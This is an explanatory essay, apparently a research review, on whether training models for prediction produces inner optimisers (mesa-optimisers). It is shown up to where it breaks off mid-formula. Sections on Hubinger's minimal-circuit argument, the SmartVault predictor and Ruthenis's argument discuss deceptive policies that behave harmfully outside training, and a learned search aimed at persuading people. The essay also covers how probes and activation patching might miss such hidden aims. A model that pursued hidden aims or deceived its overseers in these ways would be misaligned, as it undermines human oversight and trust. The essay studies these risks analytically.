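# When training for prediction produces inner optimisers, and what narrow outputs have to do with it

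## What an inner optimiser is, and what training for prediction rewards

In machine learning, an inner optimiser, or mesa-optimiser, is a trained model, or a process within one, that searches among candidates for those that score well on some internal criterion. The word "inner" distinguishes this search from the training process, which searches among possible versions of the model for one that performs well. Inner optimisers are a concern for AI safety because training may produce an internal criterion that no programmer wrote, and that criterion may differ from the one the programmers chose.

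Many of the standard examples of inner optimisers involve agents, which are programs that learn by reward to get through a maze or win a game. A model that learns only to predict is a stranger case. It takes in text or video and gives probabilities for what comes next, and training rewards only the accuracy of those predictions. One argument that such a model would still come to run an optimisation process starts from the fact that training scores only a small part of the model's work. It scores the prediction of a next word or a few frames, but not the picture of the world the model used to make it. To judge that argument, we need fairly exact definitions of the training score and of optimisation.

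### Training a model to predict

A language model takes a stretch of text and gives a probability to every possible next token, which can be a word, a piece of a word or a punctuation mark. In *Speech and Language Processing*, Jurafsky and Martin (2026) describe a simplified model with a vocabulary of four words. After "So long and thanks for", it gives 0.44 to "all", 0.33 to "the", 0.15 to "your" and 0.08 to "that". To generate text, a program picks one token according to these probabilities, adds it to the end and runs the model again.

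The probabilities are the result of a long calculation. Engineers choose its form in advance but leave its constants, called weights, to be set by training. A straight line fitted to data points has two such constants, the slope and the intercept. In *Deep Learning for Physicists*, Hanada (2026) sees no conceptual difference between fitting that line and fitting a neural network, although a large language model has billions of weights.

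Choosing weights requires a number for how badly the model did, which practitioners call the loss. The prediction loss is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. If the text continues with "all", the loss at that position is −ln 0.44, or about 0.82. If it continues with "that", the loss is −ln 0.08, or about 2.53, because the model thought "that" unlikely. Over a text with $T$ positions, training uses the average:

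$$L = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} -\log p(w_{t+1}\mid w_1,\dots,w_t)$$

Here $p$ is the model's probability for the true next token $w_{t+1}$, given everything before it. With one "all" and one "that", the average is about 1.67.

Because of the logarithm, a model does best when its probabilities match how often the outcomes occur. For example, a coin that Hanada uses came up heads 17 times in 20 tosses. A predictor that gives heads a probability of 0.5 has an average loss of 0.69 on those tosses. At 0.85, the observed frequency, the loss falls to 0.42, the lowest value possible for a fixed guess. At 0.99, it rises to 0.70, because the three tails add so much to the loss.

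Gradient descent sets the model's weights. For each weight, it calculates whether the loss would rise or fall if that weight increased slightly. It then moves every weight a small step in the direction that lowers the loss, and repeats this on fresh text. Nobody has to label the data, since the next word of the text is the correct answer. At each position the model receives the true preceding text, whatever it predicted earlier, so a prediction at one position cannot change the text at the next. This stage produces a pretrained model. Companies usually train it further, first on examples of instructions and good responses, then on people's preferences between responses. In that last stage, the loss no longer measures only prediction.

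### Inside a transformer

Nearly all large language models are transformers. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes their design in terms of a running vector at each position in the text, called the residual stream. A vector is a long list of numbers, and the stream starts as the vector for the token at that position. It then passes through a stack of layers (96 in GPT-3, OpenAI's model of 2020). Each layer reads from the stream, computes something and adds the result back, so after any layer the stream is the sum of the original token vector and everything the layers so far have added. Some components, called attention heads, carry information from earlier positions to the current one, while others, called MLPs, work on a single position at a time.

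Finally, the model turns the stream into one score per token, and a function called the softmax converts the scores into probabilities that add up to one. In Jurafsky and Martin's example, the scores 1.2, 0.9, 0.1 and −0.5 become the four probabilities above.

The residual stream holds hundreds of numbers at each position in small models and tens of thousands in large ones, so it has room for much more than a choice of next token. But the number of layers is fixed, so a token that is hard to predict gets as many layers as an easy one. Any search for a single answer has to fit within those layers or build on work the model did at earlier positions.

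### What makes something an optimiser

Most of this debate relies on the definition in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019). A system is an optimiser if it searches internally through possible outputs, plans or strategies for those that score high on an objective represented within the system. Its results alone don't show whether it is an optimiser. A bottle cap, for example, keeps water in a bottle very reliably, but its designer did the searching and the cap itself does none.

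Training for prediction can produce a model that is optimised but is not itself an optimiser. Elhage and colleagues consider a transformer with no layers, which can look only at the current token. The best it can do is learn how often each token follows another, for instance that "Obama" often follows "Barack". Gradient descent optimises this table of frequencies, and the table lowers the prediction loss without comparing any options. A learned rule like this, which leads straight from features of the input to an output, is a heuristic.

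The essay *The ground of optimization* defines an optimizing system by its behaviour rather than its mechanism. Such a system tends to move from a wide range of starting points towards a small set of target states, and keeps doing so when something disturbs it. A marble in a bowl fits that description. The search definition is more useful here because the question is what training builds inside a network. Evan Hubinger made roughly this case on the podcast AXRP, arguing that to ask how likely gradient descent is to produce an optimiser, one has to know what an optimiser looks like inside. However, objectives aren't labelled in a trained network, so researchers can disagree about whether a pattern of activity amounts to a represented objective or only to a learned behaviour that works.

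The base optimiser is the training process, usually gradient descent, and its objective is the loss. An inner optimiser is an optimiser that the base optimiser may produce. Hubinger and colleagues use the term for the kind of algorithm that the network runs, and they warn against picturing a small agent lodged somewhere in the network. They also split the problem of getting a safe system in two. Outer alignment is a match between the loss and what the programmers want. Inner alignment is a match between the loss and the criterion that the inner optimiser uses, and a mismatch between them is inner misalignment. A pure predictor would be inner misaligned if it internally searched for something other than low prediction loss.

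They illustrate this with a maze in which an agent earns a reward of 1 for reaching a door, and every door in training is red. "Reach a door" and "reach something red" earn the same reward in every training maze. If the agent is then placed in a maze with blue doors and some red objects that are not doors, it may go to a door, navigate just as skilfully to a red object because it learned the other objective, or get lost.

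Something close to this happened in a 2021 experiment by Koch, Langosco and colleagues, which Jan Leike recounts in *What is inner alignment?*. An agent learned to reach a yellow gem in a maze. When the experimenters then offered it a yellow star and a red gem, it consistently took the star. Leike counts this as inner misalignment. Under the search definition, however, the result doesn't establish that the agent was an inner optimiser, because an agent that plans routes to yellow things and an agent with a learned habit of moving towards yellow would both take the star.

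Other papers use the term even more broadly. The survey *AI Deception* (2025) describes inner alignment as pursuing the intended objective rather than a correlated proxy, a description that does not mention search. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) notes a use in which "inner misalignment" covers any gap between the trained model and the best possible solution. By that standard, every imperfect weather forecasting model is misaligned, and the term no longer distinguishes a model that pursues a different objective from one that is merely inaccurate.

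### Three senses of inner optimisation, and the simulated agent

The phrase "inner optimiser" also covers several different findings, and much confusion about predictors comes from treating them as one.

The mildest case is in-context fitting. A model's weights stay fixed once training ends, but its internal activity changes with the prompt. Suppose a prompt lists the pairs 1 and 3, 2 and 5, 3 and 7, and then gives 4. A model that answers 9 may have estimated the rule from the three examples and applied it. If it reached the estimate by improving a rough guess step by step, that is arguably optimisation. But a formula can also give the slope and intercept directly, without comparing candidate values. Either way, the criterion is how well the rule fits the data in the prompt.

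A stronger claim is that the model searches over candidates, meaning that it represents several possible continuations, moves or plans and selects among them by some criterion. For example, a model that predicts the moves of strong chess players might consider a few moves and their consequences before assigning probabilities. A model's ability to fit lines in context is not evidence of this kind of search, because fitting a line doesn't involve choosing among plans.

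Neither finding shows a model pursuing an outside aim, which is what worries people most. An outside aim is a criterion about the world beyond the model's own computation and answer. For example, a forecaster would have one if it chose among forecasts by what readers would do after reading them. The chess predictor's search could serve accurate prediction and nothing else. Hubinger and colleagues assume that search gives enough structure to expect a coherent objective, but they acknowledge in a footnote that it is unclear whether search is either necessary or sufficient for one.

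Simulated agents are a separate case. When a language model continues a crime novel, a good prediction of the thief's next act has to reflect the thief's aim, but that aim belongs to the character rather than the model. A chapter later, the same model may be predicting a detective with the opposite aim. It might predict both using heuristics learned from many crime novels, or it might run a search using the character's criterion. Even if it runs a search, the criterion changes when the character does. An aim of the model's own would have to persist across characters, so even a convincing passage in which a character schemes is poor evidence that the model has one.

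### What the loss leaves open

The prediction loss depends only on the model's probabilities and the true next token. Two models that give the same probabilities on all the training text therefore have the same loss, even if one runs a search and the other uses an enormous stock of heuristics. On AXRP, the host, Daniel Filan, objected to Hubinger that gradient descent mostly selects for behaviour, so behaviour would be the natural thing to study. Hubinger accepted the premise but drew the opposite conclusion, because if behaviour in training can't distinguish the search from the heuristics, something else must determine which one training produces. He looks for it in inductive biases, the tendencies of a training method to reach some internal solutions more readily than others. Which one training produces matters because the two models can behave differently on data unlike the training data.

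Exact ties are probably rare in practice. A model with a limited number of weights cannot store a rule for every chess position, so if a search gives better probabilities on the positions its rules do not cover, the loss will favour the search. Where simple rules already predict well, the loss gives a search no advantage. The loss therefore selects for whatever process produces good probabilities within the available weights and layers, and which process that is on a given task remains an open question. Hubinger and colleagues proposed general conditions that would favour inner optimisers, and the argument from narrow outputs adds another reason to expect them in predictors, but neither is a substitute for examining the network itself.

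### Probes and activation patching

Researchers have two common tools for looking inside a model. The first, a probe, is a small classifier. An experimenter runs the model on many inputs, records the activations at some layer, and trains the classifier to predict a chosen fact from them, such as whether a word is a noun. If the classifier succeeds, the activations contain information about that fact.

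A model's activations may contain information that the model never uses. *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) reviews experiments on this. Ravichander and colleagues built training data in which a certain property didn't help with the task, and probes could still learn to read that property from the resulting model. Elazar and colleagues removed properties from a model's activations and found that this may have little effect on the model's performance, even when a probe reads the property easily. A powerful probe can also memorise its training labels, so Hewitt and Liang gave probes a control task with random labels and measured how much better they did on the real task. A probe also finds only what the experimenter thought to look for, which is a serious limit if the model has an aim that nobody anticipated.

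Activation patching directly tests whether a model uses the information in its activations. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) gives the example of a model that completes "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome". The experimenter runs the model on "The Louvre is in" and saves its activations, then runs it on the Colosseum prompt but overwrites the activations in one place with the saved ones. If the output shifts from "Rome" towards "Paris", that place carries information about the landmark and the answer depends on it. Patching the parts that handle English grammar doesn't cause this shift, because they do the same work on both prompts.

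Copying activations from a run with the right behaviour into a run without it tests whether they are sufficient to restore the behaviour. The reverse copy tests whether they are necessary. When either of two components can produce the behaviour alone, disabling one changes nothing, so the necessity test misses both. The sufficiency test misses them when the behaviour requires both, because restoring only one has no effect. Networks also contain backup components that take over when a main one fails, and Heimersheim and Nanda cite a finding that the backup compensated for about 70 per cent of the lost effect. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) reports that the choice of metric and method can change the conclusion, based on tests of models with up to six billion weights.

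Suppose a probe on the chess predictor could read off a move two turns ahead, and patching that information changed the model's next move. This would be good evidence that the model uses a representation of the future. It would not show that the model searches, since the model might follow a single expected line of play without comparing it with others. To show search, an experimenter would need to find at least two candidates in the activations and something that ranks them, then change the model's choice by altering the ranking. To show an outside aim, the experimenter would also need to know what the ranking is about. Patching results hold only for the kinds of prompt compared, so the experimenter could miss an aim that affects the output only in unusual circumstances.

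## The conditions proposed in 2019

A search and a good enough set of heuristics can achieve the same prediction loss, so Hubinger and colleagues looked for features of the task and the training method that would favour one over the other. They argued from theory rather than experiment. They expected inner optimisers mainly in systems more advanced than those of 2019, and they thought it would be hard to tell whether a given network was one.

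*Risks from Learned Optimization* is also mostly about agents that learn by reward. A reader of *Conditions for Mesa-Optimization*, the forum version of this part of the paper, pointed out that it barely discussed predictors, although a predictor trained on varied enough data might also become an optimiser. Several of the conditions look different for a next-token predictor.

### A toy model of training and run time

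A system performs well only if some process selects good behaviour from among many bad alternatives. Hubinger and colleagues measure this selection in bits. Each bit halves the set of possibilities, so picking one option out of 1,024 takes ten bits. The base optimiser can do the selecting during training by tuning heuristics, or the trained network can do it at run time by searching.

Tuning has to cover every situation that the network will meet, while a run-time search works only on the situation at hand. The toy model expresses this trade-off as

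$$x^* = \arg\max_x \left[\frac{P - f(x)}{N} + x\right], \quad \text{with } f(x) \le P$$

Here $N$ is the number of distinct situations, each of which needs its own policy, or rule for what to do. $P$ is the total selection, in bits, that the base optimiser can apply, and is roughly proportional to the number of training steps. The network does $x$ bits of selection in each situation, and $f(x)$ is the number of bits the base optimiser must use to build a network that can do this. The remainder, $P - f(x)$, goes into tuning and is split across the $N$ situations. $x^*$ is the value of $x$ that gives the most selection per situation.

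The paper leaves $f$ unspecified. Suppose that $P$ is 10,000 and $f(x) = x^2$, so that a search twice as powerful uses four times as much of the budget to build. A small increase in $x$ adds that amount to the second term and subtracts $2x/N$ times that amount from the first. The total is therefore highest when $2x/N = 1$, or $x = N/2$, provided the budget allows it.

| Situations ($N$) | Best $x$ | Tuning per situation | Total | Share done at run time | Total without inner search |
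|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 | 997.5 | 1,002.5 | 0.5% | 1,000 |
| 100 | 50 | 75 | 125 | 40% | 100 |
| 200 | 100 | 0 | 100 | 100% | 50 |

With ten situations, inner search is hardly worth building. With 200, it doubles the total, and the base optimiser puts its whole budget into it. Beyond 200 situations, $x$ stays at 100 because no budget is left for a stronger search.

The smooth shift in the table comes from the choice of $x^2$. If each bit of search took a flat 50 bits to build, inner search would get none of the budget below 50 situations and all of it above. The formula also treats a bit of tuning as worth as much as a bit of search, and it assumes that the base optimiser finds the best split between them, which gradient descent may not do.

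Hubinger and colleagues also assume that $f$ doesn't depend on $N$, because an optimisation algorithm looks much the same whatever it is applied to. One forum reader called this plainly false, since efficient search depends on knowledge of the domain. For example, deciding whether a list of logical conditions can all hold at once is hard in general but easy if each condition involves only two variables. The reply was that $f$ only has to be roughly independent of $N$.

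For text, the most doubtful assumption is that every situation needs its own policy. $N$ would be enormous if each of the practically endless possible passages needed one, but a rule of grammar helps with nearly all of them. Another reader made this point about GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model, which handled many tasks with a single way of predicting. The relevant $N$ is the number of situations in which shared rules fail, which nobody has counted.

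*Risks from Learned Optimization* acknowledges in a footnote that $x$ also has a ceiling, because a network has limited computation at run time. In a transformer, the fixed number of layers helps to set that ceiling. If the ceiling were 20 bits in the example above, a network facing 200 situations would get 20 bits from search and 48 from tuning, so search would supply 29 per cent of the total instead of 100.

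### Tasks that favour search

The toy model formalises the first condition, variety. Simple rules are enough for perfect play at tic-tac-toe, so training need not produce a search. In chess or Go, most positions are new, and a search can work out a good move for each one. Hubinger and colleagues therefore suggest that developers could make inner optimisers less likely by training many systems on narrow tasks instead of one system on everything. By contrast, training a language model on a large share of the internet gives one system a wide variety of tasks.

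Some readers doubted that variety creates much need for search. One thought that a large enough network could reach any level of performance with heuristics alone. Another offered a game as a counterexample. Two players take turns adding an A or a B to a string of characters, and after each turn a function called SHA256 replaces the string with a scrambled version of it. The first player wins if the string's first bit is 1 after ten turns. Even a tiny change to the string alters the scrambled version unpredictably, so players can't tell from the current string who is winning and have to look ahead. The first reader then limited the claim to "realistic" tasks, but didn't know how to define them.

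Search can be useful for a task even when a model can't do enough computation to carry it out. Suppose a language model had to predict the moves of perfect players of this game. Search would lower its loss, but searching the whole game from the first turn takes 2,046 applications of SHA256, which the transformer would have to fit into its fixed number of layers.

The second condition is that good performance requires a complicated policy while training favours simple ones. A list of every turn through a long maze takes up more space than a general method for finding a path. A base optimiser that favours short programs might therefore produce a network that can solve any maze, even if its training contained only one. Hubinger and colleagues regard a search as a compressed form of the policy it produces.

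*Gradient descent doesn’t select for inner search*, a forum essay from 2022, objects that the shortest program is often very slow. One of the shortest sorting programs shuffles a list at random until it is in order. Human programmers often accept slow programs because their own time costs more than the computer's, but gradient descent adjusts the weights of a calculation whose size is already fixed. The essay's example is a calculation limited to 50 steps in sequence, 100 million multiplications and additions per step, and 100 kilobytes of working memory. A search has to use some of these resources, and the same computation might give better results if used for better heuristics.

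This is a strong objection for most text, which is full of regularities that heuristics can use. It is weaker for a passage that sets a new puzzle. According to the essay, search could still win in randomised mazes, where there are few shortcuts to learn.

The essay's definition of search requires evaluating many candidates, so its conclusion is narrower than it may sound. John Wentworth, an alignment researcher whose case for compact search the essay quotes, uses "search" for any general method of solving problems. By that standard, a person who solves a hard problem through analogies and subproblems is searching, even if they consider only a few dozen complete solutions. A network could do the same without the computation needed to list thousands of candidates.

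The presence of people is the condition that applies most directly to language models. People pursue aims, so a system that predicts them may need to reason about optimisation. Hubinger and colleagues suggest that the system could then reuse that reasoning to do its own optimising. They add that modelling humans may help whenever humans produced the training data, and humans wrote nearly all the text that language models learn from.

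Readers of the forum version found two ideas mixed here. A network might represent a person's reasoning as a fact about the world, or it might become a human-like reasoner because that is a good way to reproduce what people write. Only the second would make the network an optimiser with human-like goals. One reader also doubted the step from reasoning about a process to carrying it out, since being able to reason about photosynthesis doesn't enable a system to photosynthesise. Arithmetic is a closer parallel, but knowing its rules in the abstract may still take different machinery from adding two numbers. One defender of the argument still called it "pretty speculative".

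### What the network can hold and what training can reach

Even if a search would predict better than heuristics, gradient descent has to be able to find it. Hubinger and colleagues call this condition reachability. Gradient descent moves in small steps, so it can miss a good algorithm if everything close to that algorithm performs badly. A search needs a way to produce candidates, a way to score them and a way to act on the scores, and the first may be useless without the others.

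Training may produce an inner optimiser more easily in a next-token predictor than in a game-playing agent. A predictor has to give probabilities to several continuations, so representing more than one candidate could lower the loss even before the model can compare them. Scoring the candidates roughly could then lower it a little further, and better scoring a little more. This makes a gradual path plausible, but it doesn't show that training follows one.

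Model capacity, the range of algorithms that a network can represent, affects the likelihood of an inner optimiser in two opposite ways. A model that stores a separate answer for every input can never be an optimiser, and a network that can represent more algorithms is more likely to have room for a search. But greater capacity also puts less pressure on the network to compress its policy. A larger language model could use its extra weights for search or for more heuristics, and we can't tell which from its size alone.

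Simplicity bias should favour search if search is the simplest way to get good predictions. The bias can come from a penalty on the weights, from sharing weights between parts of a network, or from neural networks' tendency to fit simple functions. A transformer applies the same weights at every position in the text, which pushes it towards general rules, but its layers normally have separate weights. A program can repeat a search step that is written once, whereas a transformer that repeats the step in ten layers has to learn it ten times. Search therefore loses some of its advantage in simplicity.

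It is also unclear what kind of simplicity gradient descent favours. A commenter on the 2022 essay argued that behaviours with short descriptions occupy more of the space of possible weights, so training from a random start is more likely to reach them. The author replied that gradient descent favours functions that are small by a numerical measure, which may not have short descriptions. The author's counterexample was a model consisting of a single square grid of numbers, whose behaviour generally has no description shorter than the grid itself.

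A penalty on running time should work against search, because it favours computing answers in advance. A standard transformer has a fixed number of layers and no such penalty, so finishing early brings no benefit. Search is therefore a disadvantage only if it uses layers that would otherwise do something more useful.

Memory between steps favours search because a network can save partial results and continue later. Hubinger and colleagues had in mind recurrent networks, which pass their internal activity from one step to the next. A transformer's attention heads can also fetch results from earlier positions, but each layer can use only what lower layers produced there. This memory therefore lets the transformer do more work in parallel, but it doesn't lengthen the longest chain of steps behind a prediction. The chain can continue when the model generates text and reads its own tokens, but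 during pretraining the model reads only the training text, not its own output.

Finally, programmers can build a search into the system and let the network learn only the criterion that the search uses. The network then benefits less from learning a second search of its own. One forum contributor noted that this also gives programmers more control, since they know where the criterion is. Ordinary next-token training includes no such search. Adding a program after training to compare several continuations does not change what the weights have already learned.

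### Is the smallest circuit ever an optimiser?

The effect of time penalties led Hubinger and colleagues to conjecture that neither the smallest nor the shallowest boolean circuit that solves a problem can be an inner optimiser. A boolean circuit is a loop-free arrangement of logic gates. Its size is its number of gates, and its depth is the length of the longest chain of gates from input to output. If the conjecture is true, a strong enough preference for fast computation might prevent inner optimisers.

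The conjecture grew out of a narrower question that Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, asked in 2018 in *Open question*. He worried about a process that predicts well only because this serves some other goal, and that might stop predicting well when circumstances change. He suspected that the smallest circuit would never contain such a process. If a circuit computes whether it should predict well and the answer is always "yes", replacing that computation with a fixed "yes" would save some gates.

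Christiano's intuition doesn't rule out search in general, because deleting the reasoning about whether to predict well leaves in place any search that helps with the prediction. Some tasks also require comparisons, such as finding the largest of ten numbers, so even the smallest circuit for that task might count as an optimiser if the search definition is read literally.

Christiano also explained why his narrower claim would be hard to prove. The natural way to prove it would be to show how to construct a smaller circuit from any circuit that contains such a process. But cryptographic methods could scramble the process so thoroughly that no efficient procedure could find the part to remove.

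Later in 2019, in *Are minimal circuits deceptive?*, Evan Hubinger argued against the narrower claim. He supposed that for some set of tasks, such as classifying an image using a supplied batch of examples, the smallest circuit would do machine learning of its own, searching for a good policy and then running it. He also supposed that on at least one of these tasks the policy it found would be deceptive, meaning that it would behave harmfully outside its training. He then combined the tasks into one large task that starts at random in any of them. The smallest circuit for the large task is the same circuit as before, so it is deceptive too. A preference for small circuits applies to the outer circuit, but the policy it finds need not be small or fast.

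One commenter questioned the first supposition, arguing that we use machine learning because we don't know how to write the solution directly, whereas the smallest circuit could already contain it. Hubinger replied that a stored list of answers grows with the number of tasks, while a learning algorithm stays the same size. For example, he doubted that anything could do much better than gradient descent at finding the lowest point of an arbitrary bowl-shaped function, once there were enough such functions to handle. The commenter agreed that a plain list would fail but still expected very good heuristics to beat learning.

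Another commenter noticed that the proof uses nothing specific to deception and would work for any other property of a circuit. The proof shows that if the smallest circuit for a set of tasks can have the property, so can the smallest circuit for a single task. It gives no independent reason to think that either circuit does. Hubinger accepted that the proof could be more general, and said he included the details about search to make his assumptions plausible. In late 2022, *getting up to speed on the speed prior in 2022*, a review of arguments about favouring fast algorithms, still warned that many of these arguments lacked formal proofs and that it was unclear how well they applied to neural networks.

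A proof of the conjecture would have little bearing on a trained transformer, which is neither the smallest nor the shallowest circuit for its task. Christiano thought the question mattered little in itself, because almost all realistic training methods strongly favour simplicity, but he valued it as practice for harder problems.

### The information funnel

Evolution is the standard example of an optimiser that produced other optimisers. Natural selection acts on genomes, and it produced people, whose brains plan and compare options. But evolution does not directly control the connections in a brain. It changes DNA, which guides the brain's growth, and the genome is far too short to list every connection. Hubinger and colleagues call this an information funnel. It favours compact instructions, and instructions for building a brain that works things out for itself may be more compact than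 a list of good responses.

Gradient descent has no such funnel, because it sets each weight directly. Hubinger and colleagues thought one might appear if a training process learned to design network architectures, since a single design procedure would have to serve many problems. The 2022 essay adds that limited bandwidth between the machines in a very large training network could have a similar effect.

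Pope (2023), in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, describes another difference between evolution and gradient descent. Animals learn a great deal during their lives, but what they have learned is lost when they die, and selection only slightly changes the mix of inherited traits. Gradient descent carries its weights from one training step to the next, so it can accumulate detailed heuristics, whereas evolution would have to give each generation the ability to learn them again.

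The funnel limits the size of a system's specification, not the size of its output. A reader can use a printed list of all the prime numbers below a billion to check whether a number in that range is prime, so the list has an enormous specification but only a yes-or-no output. A short program that prints a million digits of pi has a tiny specification and a large output. In the evolutionary case, the pressure comes from the genome being short, and it would exist however many things the brain could do or say.

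A language model's output is narrow compared with its internal activity, but the model is specified by billions of weights that gradient descent can adjust individually. The narrow output does not force those weights to encode a compact procedure instead of a vast number of heuristics. If narrow outputs make inner optimisers more likely, they must do so in a different way from the genome.

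## A video predictor and the argument from narrow outputs

A narrow output could matter because a model that has worked out a lot about a situation, but can report only a little of it, has to select what to report and how to express it. Thane Ruthenis, an alignment researcher, argued that this step might require a powerful search in a sufficiently advanced predictor. He began with an imaginary model that watches a vault.

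### The predictor in the vault

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) describes a building called the SmartVault, which protects a diamond from theft. A learned predictor takes in the camera footage so far and a possible sequence of actions by the building's machinery, and predicts what the camera will show next. A separate procedure tries many action sequences and picks one whose predicted footage people would judge good.

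Some of those sequences might replace the diamond with a fake or tamper with the camera, and the footage would still look fine. To predict that footage correctly, the predictor would have to take the tampering into account. Christiano and colleagues want a way to train the predictor to report such hidden facts, which they call its latent knowledge.

To make the problem concrete, Christiano and colleagues suppose that the predictor uses a Bayes net, a diagram of variables in which arrows run from each variable to those that depend on it. A variable might be the voltage on a wire or whether the diamond is in the room. The predictor fixes the variables for the earlier footage and the planned actions, calculates probabilities for all the others, and outputs those for the later footage. If the later footage will show a diamond only because a robber tampers with the camera, some probabilities in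 the net must reflect the tampering. They expect a real predictor to be messier and to include heuristics and perhaps some learning of its own.

The SmartVault's programmers gave it a search, outside the predictor. Ruthenis asked whether training the predictor alone could produce another search inside the predictor. A commenter wondered whether a Bayes net already counts as an optimiser, since it can work by passing messages between variables, which is arguably optimisation. Under the search definition it usually doesn't, because the procedure calculates probabilities without comparing candidate plans or outputs. Ruthenis replied that the net was only an aid to thinking, and asked for any training method that would reliably produce such a net.

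### Ruthenis's argument

Ruthenis made his case in a forum post about predictors like this one. He later gave a shorter version, which he called his current best, in a comment on Adam Scherlis's post about language models that simulate characters. The summary below combines the two.

1. Training can't score a world model directly. It can score only something that a good world model helps with, such as the later footage, the next stretch of text or the answer to a question.
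2. Gradient descent takes whatever small step lowers the loss most. Early in training the world model is crude, so the network learns shallow heuristics that turn a crude picture into a rough prediction. Some of these may stay in place after the world model has improved, and keep out better ones.
3. A capable inner optimiser would lower the loss further, because it could improve the world model by reasoning about the input, faster than gradient descent could by adjusting weights.
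4. A predictor has to do more than simulate the world. It also has to locate the relevant facts in its simulation and translate them into the required form. As the simulation grows more complex, this may come to need a general search.
5. It is unclear what that search would aim at.

He illustrated the danger with a search that is supposed to translate the model's output for people. Training might instead produce a search that aims to convince people of the output, because the two aims might be very close. The model would then use all its ability to persuade.

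Ruthenis also doubted that developers could find such searches and train them away, because a model may need search to predict people. But he was unsure whether heuristics could grow into a general problem solver, and thought that something might limit how complex they become. In the post he concluded only that a misaligned inner optimiser was plausible in a superhumanly advanced world model. In his later comment he treated one as the likely result of simply training for good predictions.

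### Proxies and early heuristics

Ruthenis is right that training for prediction scores only a proxy. Two world models have the same loss if they agree on all the footage, even if one contains a real diamond and the other a perfect fake. The loss shapes the hidden parts of a world model when they affect the footage, and experiments have found that a network can learn about the underlying state even from one-symbol answers. The parts that never affect the footage may be missing or wrong. That is a serious problem for anyone who relies on the world model, but it can arise without a search.

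The essay *Convergence Towards World-Models* gives a fuller account of how early heuristics could become entrenched. It describes a system that learns about its environment outwards from what it can observe and control, one causal link at a time. If the system's reward depends on a distant variable, and a nearer variable usually moves with it, the system will find the nearer one first and develop a heuristic for controlling it. By the time it discovers the distant variable, the old heuristic already gets most of the available reward, so a better heuristic adds little and never displaces it.

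The essay deals with systems that act for reward, but something similar could happen in the vault. Suppose a heuristic predicts that a diamond visible now will still be visible in ten minutes, and is right 90 per cent of the time. If the heuristic gives that prediction a probability of 0.9, its average loss is 0.33, and a perfect detector of thieves would remove all of it. If the diamond stays visible 99 per cent of the time, and the heuristic gives that a probability of 0.99, a perfect detector would lower the loss by only 0.06.

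Continued training can build the detector even if the gain is small, provided the data contain enough thefts and the network has room for it. When the model gives "still there" a probability of 0.99, each uneventful clip pushes its score for that answer up by 0.01 units, and each theft pushes the score down by 0.99. Over 99 uneventful clips and one theft, these pushes cancel for any part of the network that responds to all the clips alike, but not for a feature that is active only before a theft.

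Ruthenis calls these heuristics a precursor of inner optimisation, but an entrenched heuristic makes a model less like a search. To explain how heuristics could still lead to inner optimisation, *Convergence Towards World-Models* supposes that some come to contain a planning loop, which searches the world model for actions that would bring about a chosen state. Many heuristics could then share one planner, which takes less memory than a copy for each. But a predictor trained on recorded footage has no such actions to choose. It might search for the explanation that best fits the footage, or work out what a thief would do next, but neither would give it a state of the world to bring about.

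### Reasoning at run time

Ruthenis supported the claim about a capable optimiser with an argument from simplicity. A program that works out a world model as it runs may be much shorter than the finished world model. Such a program could also have any of a great many aims, while only about one world model fits the scene. He compared his reasoning to the malign-prior argument, which is about ideal predictors that weigh every possible program.

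However, the inner optimiser would have only one clip or passage to learn from at a time, while gradient descent learns from the whole training set. Ruthenis thought training might make up for this handicap, because it would build some knowledge of the world into the network before any optimiser appeared. He also accepted that working out a world model and then running it takes longer than running one that already exists. A transformer would have to do both within its fixed number of layers.

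The argument from simplicity also depends on which programs are being compared. A commenter on Scherlis's post thought that a program that just predicts text would almost have to be simpler than a brilliant mind that decides to predict text as a means to some other goal. Another pointed out that gradient descent follows a path through the weights, rather than drawing programs at random and keeping those with a low loss. We can therefore infer little about where that path ends from the number of possible aims.

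A model can lower its loss by learning from its input at run time without having an aim. For example, a model that infers a writer's habits from the first page of a letter will predict the second page better. A model that does this in-context fitting without any plans about the world predicts just as well as one that has them.

### How narrow is the output?

A choice among 100,000 tokens carries at most $\log_2 100{,}000 \approx 16.6$ bits. A residual vector of 4,096 numbers, at 16 bits each, holds 65,536 bits, nearly 4,000 times as many. Both figures are upper limits. A token that the model gave a probability of 0.44 carries only 1.2 bits, and a network can't give a separate meaning to every pattern of 65,536 bits.

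But the model outputs a probability for every possible next token. Nobody picks one of those tokens during pretraining, so pretraining doesn't require the model to select the single most important thing to say.

| Item | Raw size |
|---|---|
| One sampled token | at most 16.6 bits |
| The final residual vector | 65,536 bits |
| The full set of probabilities | 100,000 numbers, which depend on only 4,096 |
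| The true next token in the training text | at most 16.6 bits |
| One uncompressed video frame of 640 by 480 pixels in 24-bit colour | 7,372,800 bits |

The full set of probabilities can carry nearly as much information as the vector behind it, though never more. Someone who knew the output layer's weights could usually recover almost the whole vector from the exact probabilities. The narrow channel in a language model is therefore the sampled token, which plays no part in pretraining.

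The training signal is narrow in a different sense. In Jurafsky and Martin's four-word example, where the model gives "all" 0.44 and the text continues with "all", the gradient for the four scores is −0.56, 0.33, 0.15 and 0.08. Each value is the word's probability minus 1 if the word came next, or minus 0 if it didn't. With a real vocabulary the list has 100,000 entries, but they can all be calculated from the model's own probabilities and the identity of one token, which is the only information in the list that comes from outside the model.

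The claim that outputs have too few bits applies poorly to the vault predictor, because a single frame of its output is more than 100 times the size of the residual vector above. Its output is narrow only in that it leaves out facts, such as what happens behind the camera. Ruthenis's argument treats having too few bits and leaving out facts as one problem, but only the first would mean that a model has to select what to output. Leaving out facts prevents training from checking the whole world model, however large the output is.

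### The softmax bottleneck

Machine learning researchers also speak of a bottleneck at a language model's output, but they mean nearly the reverse problem, in which the residual vector is too small for the output. The output layer has a vector of weights for each token. To get a token's score, it multiplies each number in that vector by the matching number in the final residual vector and adds up the results. If $H$ has one row for each context and $W$ one row for each token, all the scores together are

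$$L = HW^\top, \qquad \operatorname{rank}(L) \le D$$

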